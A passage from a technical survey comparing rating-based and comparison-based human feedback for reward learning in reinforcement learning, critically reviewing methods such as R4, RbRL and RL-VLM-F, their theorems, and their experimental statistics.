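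A reward function is consistent if it gives every clip a higher return than all clips in lower classes. A loss is complete if every consistent reward function minimises it, and minimal if no other reward function does. Training with a complete loss never rules out the person's true reward. The rank-based loss has both properties. If a reward function is consistent, the ranks in every draw equal the ratings and the loss is 0. Conversely, any two clips from different classes appear together in some draw, so if the loss is 0 on all draws, every such pair is in the right order. The original RbRL loss is not complete, because it can be lower for a reward function that flattens the classes than for the true one.

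A second theorem allows each soft rank to be wrong by up to ε, provided that

ε < (√(2n) − 2) / (n − 2),

which is 0.45 for three classes and 0.37 for six. The paper then counts a reward function as a solution if its loss is at most ε². The proof considers a single draw, and the result needs the bound to hold for every draw. An average over draws can hide a mistake. With the swapped ratings above, the average loss is 0.11, which is below 0.45² = 0.20 although one pair is in the wrong order.

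Minimality is a weaker property than it sounds. Six clips form fifteen pairs, and the ratings order eleven of them. R4 allows any reward function that orders these eleven correctly, including one that reverses the true order within "bad". It preserves differences within a class only in that it doesn't erase them, and the ratings don't show what those differences should be. The theorem also covers only the rated clips, whereas the policy depends on the rewards for steps it has yet to take. The same theorem would hold for any loss that is zero exactly when all pairs from different classes are in order.

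Noise-free ratings are the least realistic of the three assumptions. The paper tested this assumption on the Inverted Double Pendulum task by moving a share of the simulated ratings up or down by one class. R4 with 80% of the ratings changed did about as well as RbRL with 10% changed. This kind of noise suits R4 because the average rating still rises with the true class.

### R4 against the original loss

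The cleanest comparison uses both losses to train reward models on the same fixed data, with equal numbers of clips in each class so that class imbalance does not affect the results. A simulated rater sorted the clips into four classes in Reacher and Inverted Double Pendulum and six in Half Cheetah. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs. The area under the learning curve, in thousands, measures how quickly the policy improved.

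| Task and measure | R4 | RbRL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, final return | −19.9 ± 3.5 | −39.1 ± 13.0 | 0.040 |
| Reacher, area | −10.3 ± 1.4 | −18.9 ± 6.3 | 0.053 |
| Double Pendulum, final return | 9,212 ± 273 | 8,486 ± 1,240 | 0.311 |
| Double Pendulum, area | 442 ± 59 | 207 ± 83 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah, final return | 3,638 ± 1,116 | 1,746 ± 1,380 | 0.067 |
| Half Cheetah, area | 282 ± 99 | 75 ± 90 | 0.015 |

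R4 has the better average on all six measures. The paper reports that in every task at least one difference had a p-value below 0.03, but the lowest p-value for Reacher is 0.040. Since each task had two chances to produce a significant result, 0.025 is a fairer threshold, and only the differences in learning speed in Double Pendulum and Half Cheetah meet it. The evidence that R4 learns faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that it ends up with a better policy. R4 also did better than RbRL when a small group of people provided the ratings.

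In further tests, the simulated rater kept rating while the policy trained. R4's final returns were far higher than RbRL's in four of six tasks, such as 748 ± 61 against 111 ± 210 in Cheetah, and the two were close in both Quadruped tasks. Some of the reported p-values for final returns are too small for five runs. In Walker-stand, returns of 594 ± 224 and 239 ± 133 give a p-value of about 0.03, but the paper reports 0.000.

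R4 and RbRL also differed in more than their loss in these tests. R4 had its own schedule for requesting ratings and way of choosing clips. In Cheetah, its rater started with 17 narrow classes and later merged the lowest ones, leaving ten, so early ratings carried more information about poor behaviour. The paper also measured how well each learned reward ranked the behaviour seen in training, on a scale from −1 to 1. RbRL scored 0.26 in Walker-walk, 0.02 in Cheetah and −0.01 in Humanoid, against 0.72, 0.60 and 0.63 for R4. RbRL's reward model had learned almost nothing about the order in Cheetah and Humanoid, which suggests that this version of RbRL was failing outright.

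### Using the ratings to train the policy

In all the methods so far, the ratings affect the policy only through the reward model. In *RbRL2.0*, Wu and colleagues also use them directly, to push the policy away from low-rated behaviour. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the trajectories in each class except the highest, and another to the current policy's trajectories. They then compare the policy's distribution with each of the others using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they separate. They weight the divergence for the lowest class by 1 and those for the classes above it by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06, which pushes the policy hardest away from the worst behaviour.

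The printed update maximises

(predicted return) − (weighted sum of the KL divergences).

Subtracting a divergence penalises difference, so it would pull the policy towards the low-rated behaviour, the opposite of the stated aim. But the paper's formula for the divergence also has the wrong sign in the term for the distance between the averages. Suppose low-rated clips have an average speed of 0, the policy has an average speed of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correct divergence is 2, but the printed formula gives −2 apart from a constant, and subtracting it adds 2 to the objective. The two errors therefore cancel for the averages, and the policy's average moves away as intended, but the terms that compare the spreads still pull the policy towards the low-rated clips. The code may differ from the printed formulas.

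Even with the signs corrected, it is hard to choose how strongly to push the policy away from lower-rated behaviour, because the original RbRL loss doesn't fix the scale of the reward. Pushing the policy away from bad behaviour also doesn't specify which behaviour it should move towards, and the second-highest class may contain behaviour close to the best.

Wu and colleagues compared RbRL2.0 with RbRL over ten runs per configuration. The table gives average returns with standard errors.

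| Task | Method | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | RbRL | 163 ± 42 | 239 ± 35 | 205 ± 16 | 235 ± 46 |
| Half Cheetah | RbRL2.0 | 201 ± 46 | 227 ± 17 | 183 ± 15 | 206 ± 25 |
| Walker | RbRL | 633 ± 49 | 606 ± 44 | 723 ± 41 | 798 ± 29 |
| Walker | RbRL2.0 | 724 ± 31 | 742 ± 51 | 754 ± 33 | 825 ± 26 |
| Quadruped | RbRL | 454 ± 89 | 308 ± 62 | 228 ± 40 | 200 ± 46 |
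| Quadruped | RbRL2.0 | 420 ± 44 | 477 ± 70 | 742 ± 51 | 307 ± 76 |

The largest gain, in Quadruped with five classes, is doubtful. The reported figure, 742.05 ± 50.99, is identical to the Walker result with four classes and is probably a copying error. Also, according to the text, RbRL2.0 won in Quadruped with every number of classes, but RbRL was slightly ahead with three. In Walker, RbRL2.0 had the higher average for all four class counts, although the gap with four classes was only about twice its standard error and the other gaps were smaller. In Half Cheetah, RbRL2.0 was behind for three of the four class counts.

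## Mathematical analyses of ratings against comparisons

### How much a label can carry

Suppose a person rates 100 clips and puts 20 in each of five classes. The ratings order 4,000 pairs of clips and leave 950 tied. Each rating carries at most 2.32 bits, so all 100 carry at most 232 bits, however many pairs they order, whereas 4,000 independent comparisons could carry up to 4,000 bits.

If the person accidentally rates one "very bad" clip "very good", that mistake reverses the clip's order against all 60 clips in the three middle classes, whereas a mistaken comparison reverses only one pair. If someone made 4,000 separate comparisons among the same 100 clips, each clip would appear about 80 times, and the other answers would outweigh the mistake.

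Comparisons can also make finer distinctions than ratings. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that a full order of K items contains log₂(K!) bits, which is 525 bits for 100 clips and more than five-class ratings can supply. A sorting procedure can recover that order with close to 525 comparisons, but it needs each answer before it can choose the next pair, and the answers mustn't contradict each other. Ratings can provide more information per clip viewed, since 100 viewings give at most 232 bits as ratings and 50 bits as comparisons.

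These figures are upper limits because they ignore noise. A comparison that people get right 90% of the time carries only 0.53 bits, and one they get right 73% of the time carries 0.16 bits.

### Biased ratings against unbiased comparisons

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of label in one-step decision problems, where the learner sees a state, chooses an action and gets a reward between 0 and R. The learner works offline from n labels, and its error is the average reward it loses by not choosing the best action in each state.

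In their model, a rating is a number h(r, ε), where r is the true reward and ε is normally distributed noise. The average over the noise, h̄(r), is the expected rating, and its shape describes the rater's bias. Ji and colleagues assume that h̄ always increases with r, that the noise is symmetric around the expected rating, and that the bias does not stretch or shrink the gaps between rewards too drastically. In their main example, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the expected rating is the square of the true reward:

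h(r, ε) = r² + r² ε|ε|.

Squaring keeps the order of the rewards but changes the gaps between them. The table shows the effect on three pairs of actions whose true rewards differ by 0.1. For simplicity, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 at every reward. The last column gives the number of ratings per action at which the gap between the expected ratings equals one standard error. Without bias, this number would be 50 for every pair.

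| True rewards | Expected ratings | Gap | Ratings per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.20 and 0.30 | 0.10 | 50 |
| 0.9 and 1 | 0.81 and 1 | 0.19 | 14 |

This bias makes poor actions harder to tell apart and good ones easier. It matters most for methods that treat ratings as numbers. The original RbRL loss uses only the order of the classes, which the bias preserves, but the bias still affects how finely the classes divide the rewards. If the rater divides the squared scale into five equal parts, "very bad" covers true rewards from 0 to 0.45, while "very good" covers only 0.89 to 1.

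Ji and colleagues analyse the lower confidence bound (LCB) algorithm for ratings. It averages the ratings of each action, subtracts a penalty that is larger for actions with few ratings, and picks the action with the highest result. For comparisons, they fit rewards with the Bradley–Terry model and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across rewards close to the fitted ones.

| Labels | What the data cover | Error |
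|---|---|---|
| Biased ratings | at least the best actions | may not shrink as n grows |
| Biased ratings, noise distribution known | at least the best actions | at most of order h̄⁻¹(1/√n) |
| Biased ratings | all actions equally | at least of order h̄⁻¹(1/√n) in some problems |
| Unbiased comparisons | enough pairs to judge the best actions | at most of order 1/√n |

With the squared bias, h̄⁻¹(1/√n) is n^(−1/4). Halving the error then takes 16 times as many ratings, compared with four times as many labels for an error of order 1/√n. On these bounds, comparisons do better when the bias in ratings is extreme.

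The proofs support less than the table suggests. The problem in which LCB never improves has n² actions for n ratings, or a million actions for 1,000 ratings, and the proof relies on the rater seeing each poor action at most once. With a fixed set of actions, the average ratings would settle and LCB would find the best action. The bound for comparisons gives no guarantee in this problem either, because it contains a term that increases with the number of actions and, with n² actions, grows without limit as n increases.

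The proof of the n^(−1/4) lower bound for the squared bias is also incomplete. It uses two actions with rewards near 0.5, where squaring leaves the difference almost unchanged, so ratings separate them at the usual rate. The example also violates the paper's condition on gaps near 0.5. A slow rate can occur near 0, as the top row of the first table shows, provided the ratings of poor actions are noisy.

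The bound for comparisons also has a very large constant, which grows exponentially with the square root of the number of state–action pairs. With 100 pairs and rewards up to 1, the constant is about 22,000, and the main term of the bound falls below 1 only after about 50 billion comparisons. The bound therefore describes how the error eventually shrinks, but gives little information about the error in a study with a few hundred labels.

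### The same bias in both kinds of label

Assuming that ratings are biased and comparisons are not favours comparisons from the start, so Ji and colleagues add a model in which comparisons also depend on the biased reward h̄(r). They consider one state and two actions, with expected ratings between 0 and 1, equal numbers of ratings for each action, and additive noise of variance σ². They conclude that identifying the better action takes less than 0.25σ² times as many ratings as comparisons, so comparisons have no provable advantage when σ is 2 or less.

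The factor 0.25 is the ratio of two tail bounds, so it doesn't convert exactly between ratings and comparisons. With normal noise and expected ratings of 0.4 and 0.6, a direct calculation shows that finding the better action with 95% probability takes about 270 comparisons or 271σ² ratings. These numbers are nearly equal at σ = 1, where the noise is as large as the whole range of expected ratings. With less noise, fewer ratings than comparisons are needed in this model, and at σ = 0.5, 68 ratings are enough.

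However, the model also makes comparisons very noisy. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the best possible action only a 73% chance of beating the worst. If people chose as if the scores were ten times as far apart, they would pick the better of the two actions 88% of the time, and the break-even point for small gaps would fall to σ = 0.1. The result therefore depends on what counts as "equally noisy".

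Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that people's comparisons probably contain less bias and noise than their ratings. Testing this would require clips with known rewards. Repeated ratings of those clips would show the shape of h̄ and the noise at each reward level, and repeated comparisons would show how accuracy rises with the gap in reward between two clips.

### When the noise decides

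Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, treat the choice between scores and comparisons as depending on how noisy each is. They assume that d items have true values between −B and B. A score is an item's value plus normal noise of variance σ_c². A comparison is the sign of the difference between two items' values after normal noise of variance σ_o² is added to that difference. This model of comparisons is the Thurstone model, which is closely related to Bradley–Terry.

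If n labels are spread evenly over the items or pairs, the best achievable mean squared error in the worst case is dσ_c²/n for scores. For comparisons it lies between

0.0008κ × dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o²/n,

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)) and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Both errors are proportional to d/n, so the choice depends on the noise and the range of values, not on the number of items or labels. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion.

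The theorem's constants are too far apart to locate the threshold. If B equals σ_o, the two constants for comparisons are about 0.00002 and 10,000. When the true differences are small and there are many labels, a standard large-sample calculation gives comparisons an error of about 0.79dσ_o²/n, which is lower than the error for scores if σ_o² is below about 1.27σ_c². If people compared two clips by silently scoring each, with independent errors, and picking the higher score, σ_o² would be 2σ_c² and scores would have the lower error. Comparisons can therefore have lower error only if people judge a difference more accurately than two separate scores would allow.

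Shah and colleagues found signs of this in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each, they randomly assigned 100 workers to a scoring or a comparison version of a task. They then converted the scores into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
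| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers. The times are for whole tasks, not single answers. Comparisons had the lower error in every case. This counters the common argument that scores must be at least as informative as comparisons because they can be converted into comparisons. That argument would hold if people compared items by scoring each one first.

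Fewer errors per label did not always give better estimates. Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true values in three of the tasks. Comparisons roughly halved the squared error for city distances, from 0.330 with scores to 0.168, but made little difference for spelling mistakes, where the error was 0.350 with scores and 0.358 with comparisons. The workers' scores were open-ended or fine-grained numbers, so these error rates don't apply to five-class ratings of robot clips. Shah and colleagues advise researchers to collect a few labels of each kind on items with known answers and measure both noise levels before choosing a format.

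The error also depends on which pairs people compare. In the analysis by Shah and colleagues, the total squared error grows as d³ instead of d² if people compare items thoroughly within two groups but only one pair links the groups. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the number of comparisons needed likewise depends on how well the pairs connect the items and how far apart the items' rewards are.

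### Raters who use the scale differently

When several people rate, one person's "ok" may be another's "good". Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that scores can still carry information beyond the order in which each person ranks the items, although many researchers have concluded that they don't. The proof allows each rater to turn true values into scores by a different, unknown rule, and requires only that a higher value always gets a higher score.

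In the simplest case, two raters each score one of two items, assigned at random. Suppose the items' true values are 0.8 and 0.2. The first rater reports the true value and the second adds 1, so the second rater's item always gets the higher score. Picking the higher-scored item is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule beats a coin toss for every pair of raters.

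A randomised rule can do better than chance. It picks the item with the higher score with probability (1 + w)/2, where w grows with the difference D between the scores, for example w = D/(1 + D). If the lenient rater gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.2, and the rule is right with probability 0.81. If the lenient rater gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.2, and the rule is right with probability 0.36. The average over the two cases is 0.58. The rule works because the scores are further apart when the lenient rater has the better item. If both raters reported true values, however, the rule would be right only 69% of the time, while simply picking the higher score would always be right.

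Wang and Shah extend the result to rankings of many items. If every possible true ranking is equally likely, and each reviewer scores one pair, a method that uses the scores beats every method that uses only their order. Like R4's theorem, the main results assume noiseless scores, though an appendix extends the two-item result to noisy ones. Wang and Shah also exclude quick online jobs, where people's scores may contradict their own comparisons.

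Five-class ratings violate the assumption that a higher value always gets a higher score, because clips with different values can share a class. Part of the argument still holds. In the two-item case, the randomised rule is never worse than a coin toss, and it is better if at least one rater would put the two clips in different classes. The size of the improvement depends on how differently people use the scale, which a researcher could measure by having them all rate the same clips.

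### Shared shifts, strength and longer behaviour

If a rater is stricter on some days, fitting the differences between their numerical ratings can remove the shift. The rater might give two items 1 and 3 on a strict day and 2 and 4 on a lenient one, but the difference is 2 on both days. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare fitting ratings directly with fitting their differences for language models, where the shift affects all answers to the same prompt. Fitting differences removes the error caused by the shift but can increase the error from noise, especially when few pairs differ in the features that matter. For linear reward models, neither method is always better. The theory assumes numerical rewards, so it compares two ways of using the same ratings and doesn't cover binary choices. Applying it to people would require measuring how far their standards shift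 between sessions, relative to the noise in a single rating.

Graded comparisons can also be less noisy than binary ones. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove that finer grades tighten a standard bound on the error of the reward model. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B. A binary label, 1 for A and 0 for B, has a variance of 0.16. If raters instead answer "A" 60% of the time and "equal" (counted as 0.5) 40% of the time, the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06. The proof holds only if the average label matches the share of people who prefer A. So "slightly better" might have to mean that 75% of people would prefer that answer, and a researcher would have to check whether raters use it that way.

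Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm using only binary comparisons can always find the preferred language model. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical answer, an improvement worth 100, while another polishes two other answers, improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of three comparisons, although the first is far better overall. They add that rating categories don't solve the problem, because a 5 isn't five times as good as a 1. They instead ask people how much they would pay for each improvement, which measures its value directly if people state amounts consistently.

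For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, separate theorems show that either ratings or comparisons can be enough to learn a near-optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti et al., 2025) proves this for a single category rating per episode. Its rater chooses categories at random according to a softmax formula, and its algorithm aims for the highest expected category number and knows how actions change the state. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) proves a similar result for one Bradley–Terry comparison per pair of episodes, without assuming that the algorithm has this knowledge. The bound on total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes in the first result and usually faster in the second, but the second problem is also harder, so the difference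 doesn't show which label is better.

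## Experiments with simulated and AI raters

A simulated rater computes its labels from the task's true reward, which is hidden from the agent. It either prefers whichever of two clips has the higher total reward or rates a single clip by the range its total falls into. Because no human has to provide these labels, researchers can train many agents on preferences and many on ratings, then measure how much true reward the agents earn. AI raters, usually vision-language models, judge images instead of total reward and can make mistakes.

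### Exact scores against comparisons

Christiano and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2017. Their simulated rater reported the exact total reward of a clip, and the reward model learned to predict that total by least squares. On the robotics tasks, with 700 labels and five runs per method, comparisons worked much better than scores. In the Atari games, with 5,500 labels and three runs, the two methods performed very differently, but neither was consistently better.

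An exact score is more informative than a comparison, because two scores show both which clip is better and by how much. The scores must therefore have done worse because of how the model was fitted to them. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the rewards, which varies a great deal in continuous control. Suppose a clip from early in training has a total reward of 2 and a later one has 200. If the model is 10% off on both, the squared errors are 0.04 and 400, so training concentrates on the later clip and almost ignores the early one. The Bradley–Terry loss avoids this, because it is close to zero for any pair where the model predicts a large difference in the right direction. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues clipped the rewards, so the model effectively had to predict only their sign and the scale did no harm.

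The experiment is weak evidence about category ratings, because a five-class rating can't vary by a factor of 100 and the original RbRL loss uses the order of the classes rather than numerical targets. The clipped rewards in the Atari games are the closest to category ratings, and comparisons had no consistent advantage in those games.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, also fitted ratings by least squares, but on a scale from 1 to 10. Their simulated rater divides the range of returns into ten equal parts, so the rating rises linearly with the true return, apart from rounding. This suits least squares, and no clip can dominate the loss. They tested six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks (six in locomotion, one in manipulation and three in driving), with five runs each. They trained the reward models for ratings and comparisons on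 fixed sets of 10,000 clips, taken from policies at many stages of training. They describe the kinds of feedback as competitive with one another, and name neither ratings nor comparisons as the best.

The two kinds of feedback that generally did best label groups of similar states instead of clips. In one, the simulated rater gives a group's average reward, and in the other it picks the better of two groups. Since one is absolute and the other relative, what the rater judged seems to have mattered more than whether it scored or compared. A label on a group also describes its states directly, rather than the sum of rewards over a clip's fifty steps.

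### The original RbRL loss against comparisons

White and colleagues compared their method with a preference-based baseline on two simulated robots, Walker and Quadruped. They gave each method 1,000 labels in Walker and 2,000 in Quadruped, and ran each version ten times. They defined the classes by dividing the range of total rewards a clip could earn into n equal parts. In Walker, more classes gave better results, and ratings with five or six classes beat comparisons. In Quadruped, ratings with two or three classes beat comparisons, and performance fell as the number of classes rose.

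White and colleagues report no single number of classes that beat comparisons in both tasks, so a designer who must choose the number in advance can't count on the better result. The pattern seems real, because the original method showed the same opposite trends in the group's later experiments for RbRL2.0.

Classes of equal width can be a poor choice early in training. With two classes, a clip must earn half the maximum to count as "good", and until one does, all clips get the same label. With six classes, a clip needs only a sixth of the maximum to reach the second class, which may be why more classes helped in Walker. White and colleagues suspect that the threshold placement also caused the decline in Quadruped, and expect better results from optimising it.

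The way the program chose clips may also have put ratings at a disadvantage. It requested a rating for the clip on which several reward models' predictions varied most. Suppose one model predicts returns of 1 and 2 for two clips, and another predicts 3 and 6. Both models rank the clips in the same order and have the same RbRL loss, but their predictions vary twice as much on the second clip. The program would therefore request a rating for that clip, even though the models differ only in scale. For comparisons, the program chose pairs by how much the models' predictions of the winner differed, which is less sensitive to scale.

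### R4 against three preference-based methods

R4, the rating method that fits only the order of the clips, has been tested most widely against preference-based methods. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* compares it on six tasks with PEBBLE and two later methods: SURF, which adds data augmentation, and QPA, which collects labels on behaviour close to that of the current policy. Every method received the same number of labels. The table gives the average final return over five runs, with the original RbRL method in the last column.

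| Task | R4 | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | RbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 737 | 246 | 367 | 627 | 77 |
| Walker-stand | 594 | 154 | 293 | 215 | 239 |
| Cheetah-run | 748 | 464 | 496 | 502 | 111 |
| Quadruped-walk | 501 | 107 | 142 | 59 | 438 |
| Quadruped-run | 451 | 215 | 120 | 63 | 467 |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 | 30 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

R4 beat all three preference-based methods on every task, usually by a wide margin. It also learned faster on average in all 18 pairings, measured by the area under the learning curve. The paper treats a difference in learning speed as significant if its p-value is below 0.0125, a threshold that allows for four comparisons per task.

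| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.649 |
| Walker-stand | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.020 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Quadruped-run | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Humanoid-stand | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Ten of the 18 differences are significant, and R4 was significantly faster than all three preference-based methods in Quadruped-run and Humanoid-stand. The paper's p-values support a significant lead over all four baselines, including RbRL, only in Humanoid-stand, although the paper claims such a lead in three tasks.

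The paper's p-values for final returns are much lower, but some are too small for five runs, as in its comparison with RbRL. In Walker-walk, R4 scored 737 ± 173 and QPA 627 ± 199. With five runs each, that gives a p-value of about 0.4, but the reported value is 0.005. A test on 50 results per method would give the reported value, as well as the two reported for the Quadruped tasks against RbRL. The tests probably counted single episodes as separate runs. If the reported spreads are differences between runs, R4's final return is significantly higher than those of all three preference-based methods only in Humanoid-stand.

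These results favour R4, but not ratings in general. In Cheetah-run, R4 came first and RbRL, the other rating method, came last. RbRL also did worse than PEBBLE in Walker-walk, although White and colleagues had found that ratings did better than preferences in Walker with five or six rating classes. In Quadruped, RbRL did better than preferences in both papers. The choice of loss and settings can evidently matter as much as the choice between ratings and comparisons.

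R4 collects more feedback early in training and selects clips by its own rule, but neither seems to explain why it outperformed the baselines. The baselines did no better with R4's feedback schedule, and R4 performed about as well without the schedule and the selection rule in two of three tasks.

The number of classes is a more likely cause. R4's simulated rater began with 13 to 17 classes, depending on the task, with thresholds set by hand. In Walker-stand, the thresholds run up to 1,000, and five of them lie between 130 and 170. PEBBLE's final return on that task was 154, so the rater could make fine distinctions among policies that had learned very little. A person would have to recognise those distinctions in short clips, and 17 classes is more than people could tell apart in the experiments George Miller reviewed.

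A reward that ranked behaviour more accurately didn't always produce a better policy. In Cheetah-run, the rewards learned by the three preference-based methods matched the true ranking more closely (0.81 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect) than R4's did (0.60), but R4's policy scored about 50% higher than the best of the three. The paper measured the match on behaviour seen during training, and that behaviour may have differed between methods.

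### Ratings and comparisons in one reward model

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) fits a single reward model to up to four kinds of feedback: comparisons, ratings, demonstrations, and the moments at which a supervisor would stop the agent. It uses the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons and an ordered logit for ratings. Both give the probability of a label under the same reward function, so the program can add the log-probabilities without hand-set weights.

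The experiments used 64 ratings and 64 comparisons in three small grid worlds, and 256 of each in three control tasks. The table gives average results over ten runs, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100.

| Task | Comparisons | Ratings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with a cliff | 59 | 41 | 92 |
| Grid world with sparse reward | 80 | 59 | 82 |
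| Grid world with a trap | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| Acrobot | 74 | 99 | 84 |
| CartPole | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 48 | 57 | 73 |

Comparisons did better in the grid worlds, and ratings did better in the control tasks. The grid-world differences of 18 to 21 points could be due to chance, since similar tests in two of these worlds have standard errors of 10 to 15 points. Baur and colleagues also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one in the grid worlds, with 0 being a perfect match. Ratings and comparisons were nearly equal, at 0.59 and 0.61 in the world with the cliff.

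Using both kinds of label together beat using either alone in four of the six tasks, but the combination had twice as many labels. When Baur and colleagues held the total number of labels fixed, combinations matched or beat the best single kind in the control tasks. In the grid worlds, one well-chosen kind often did better than a combination.

Combining the four kinds of label also protected the reward model against unexpected noise. When the ratings were noisier than the model assumed, a model trained on ratings alone kept 72% of its performance in the world with the cliff and 51% in the one with sparse reward. When the comparisons were noisier than assumed, a model trained on comparisons alone kept 79% and 25%. A model trained on all four kinds kept at least 90% in each case. The two noise levels aren't on a common scale, so these figures can't be used to judge whether ratings or comparisons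 are more robust.

Averaging reward models trained separately on each kind worked much less well than joint training on all four kinds. In the world with the cliff, averaging scored 55 and joint training scored 100. Baur and colleagues attributed this partly to differences in scale between the models.

### Vision-language models as raters

Luu and colleagues obtained both ratings and preferences from the same vision-language model, Gemini-1.5-Pro. Their own method, ERL-VLM, learns from ratings. They compared it with the preference-based method from *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which first asks the model to describe two images and how well each achieves the goal, then uses a second prompt to turn that description into a preference. ERL-VLM also uses one prompt for analysis and another for the label. Each method could make 10,000 queries in each of three manipulation tasks, and Luu and colleagues ran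 each method three times.

Luu and colleagues report success rates only as learning curves. Preferences did about as well as ratings in Drawer Open and much worse in Sweep Into and Soccer. In Soccer, the team could not reproduce the success rate reported in the original RL-VLM-F paper, so part of that gap may come from their rerun.

The gap was largest in ALFRED, a simulated household in which the agent follows written instructions, such as to pick up a spoon or cool an egg in the fridge. Agents trained on preferences learned almost nothing, while those trained on ratings did much better. The experiment allowed 1,500 queries for 20 tasks, or 75 per task, and Luu and colleagues conclude that so few preferences provide too little information.

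But in ALFRED, a rating query returned far more than one label, because the rater was prompted to rate every step in the clip. A preference query called for only one answer per pair of clips. The rated clips printed in the paper have between 7 and 15 steps. At ten steps each, 75 queries would return 750 ratings, and the ratings also show which step completed the task.

The instructions also differed. The rating prompt defines "average" to include steps that seem critical, for example because the target object has come into view. This guides the agent towards the object before it has achieved anything. The preference prompt asks only which clip better achieves the goal. On two types of task, agents trained on ratings did better than agents trained on the true reward, which comes only on completion. Luu and colleagues credit their rating prompt for this result.

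Many of the preference queries may have been wasted. Both methods used about 1,000 of the 1,500 queries before the agent began training, when the only stored experience was three human demonstrations per task. Two clips from demonstrations of the same task may show similar progress, and RL-VLM-F discards a pair if the vision-language model detects no difference, so it may have had far fewer than 75 usable preferences per task. Luu and colleagues also suspect that ambiguous pairs were a problem. Adding their noise-resistant loss to RL-VLM-F improved it only slightly, which suggests that wrong labels were not the main problem.

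The result also depends on the number of classes. In Drawer Open, where three classes worked best, Gemini sometimes rated a fully open drawer "bad" on the two-class scale, and "bad" or "very bad" on the four-class scale. Preferences matched three-class ratings in this task, so they would probably have beaten two-class and four-class ratings. Luu and colleagues recommend checking how consistent the ratings are on a few examples before choosing a scale.

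An earlier test had the opposite result. According to Katkuri and colleagues, RL-VLM-F did better on every task in the original paper than a method that prompts the vision-language model for a raw score. Both results can be right, because a raw score requires the model to place an image on a numerical scale without described levels, while the ratings "bad", "average" and "good" can correspond to a closed, partly open and fully open drawer.

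When one feedback format did better in these experiments, it was the one the researchers were proposing. Comparisons did better in the work by Christiano and colleagues and in the RL-VLM-F paper, which both favoured them, and ratings did better in the three papers on rating methods. Metz and Baur, whose teams wanted to combine kinds of feedback, found no consistent winner. This pattern could arise without biased reporting, because researchers usually know their own method best and tune it more carefully than a baseline.

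Newer vision-language work shows that preferences can succeed with far fewer than 10,000 labels when they all concern one task. Katkuri and colleagues ran RL-VLM-F with GPT-5.6 Luna and 728 pairs per task. The average success rate over five runs was 92% in Drawer Open, 39% in Door Close and 28% in Button Press. The separate analysis step had no clear benefit, since single-prompt comparisons did about as well overall with half as many calls to the model. They did not test ratings, so their results can't settle the disagreement between the two earlier papers.

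### What counts as an equal budget

Most of these experiments use equal numbers of ratings and comparisons, but the rater has to look at two clips for each comparison. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* points out that a person would have to assess twice as many clips under its preference-based methods. Other ways of equalizing the budgets give quite different numbers. The table starts from 1,000 ratings on a five-class scale.

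| What is equal | Comparisons | Clips viewed for ratings | Clips viewed for comparisons | Maximum bits, ratings | Maximum bits, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,322 | 1,000 |
| Clips viewed | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,322 | 500 |
| Maximum information | 2,322 | 1,000 | 4,644 | 2,322 | 2,322 |

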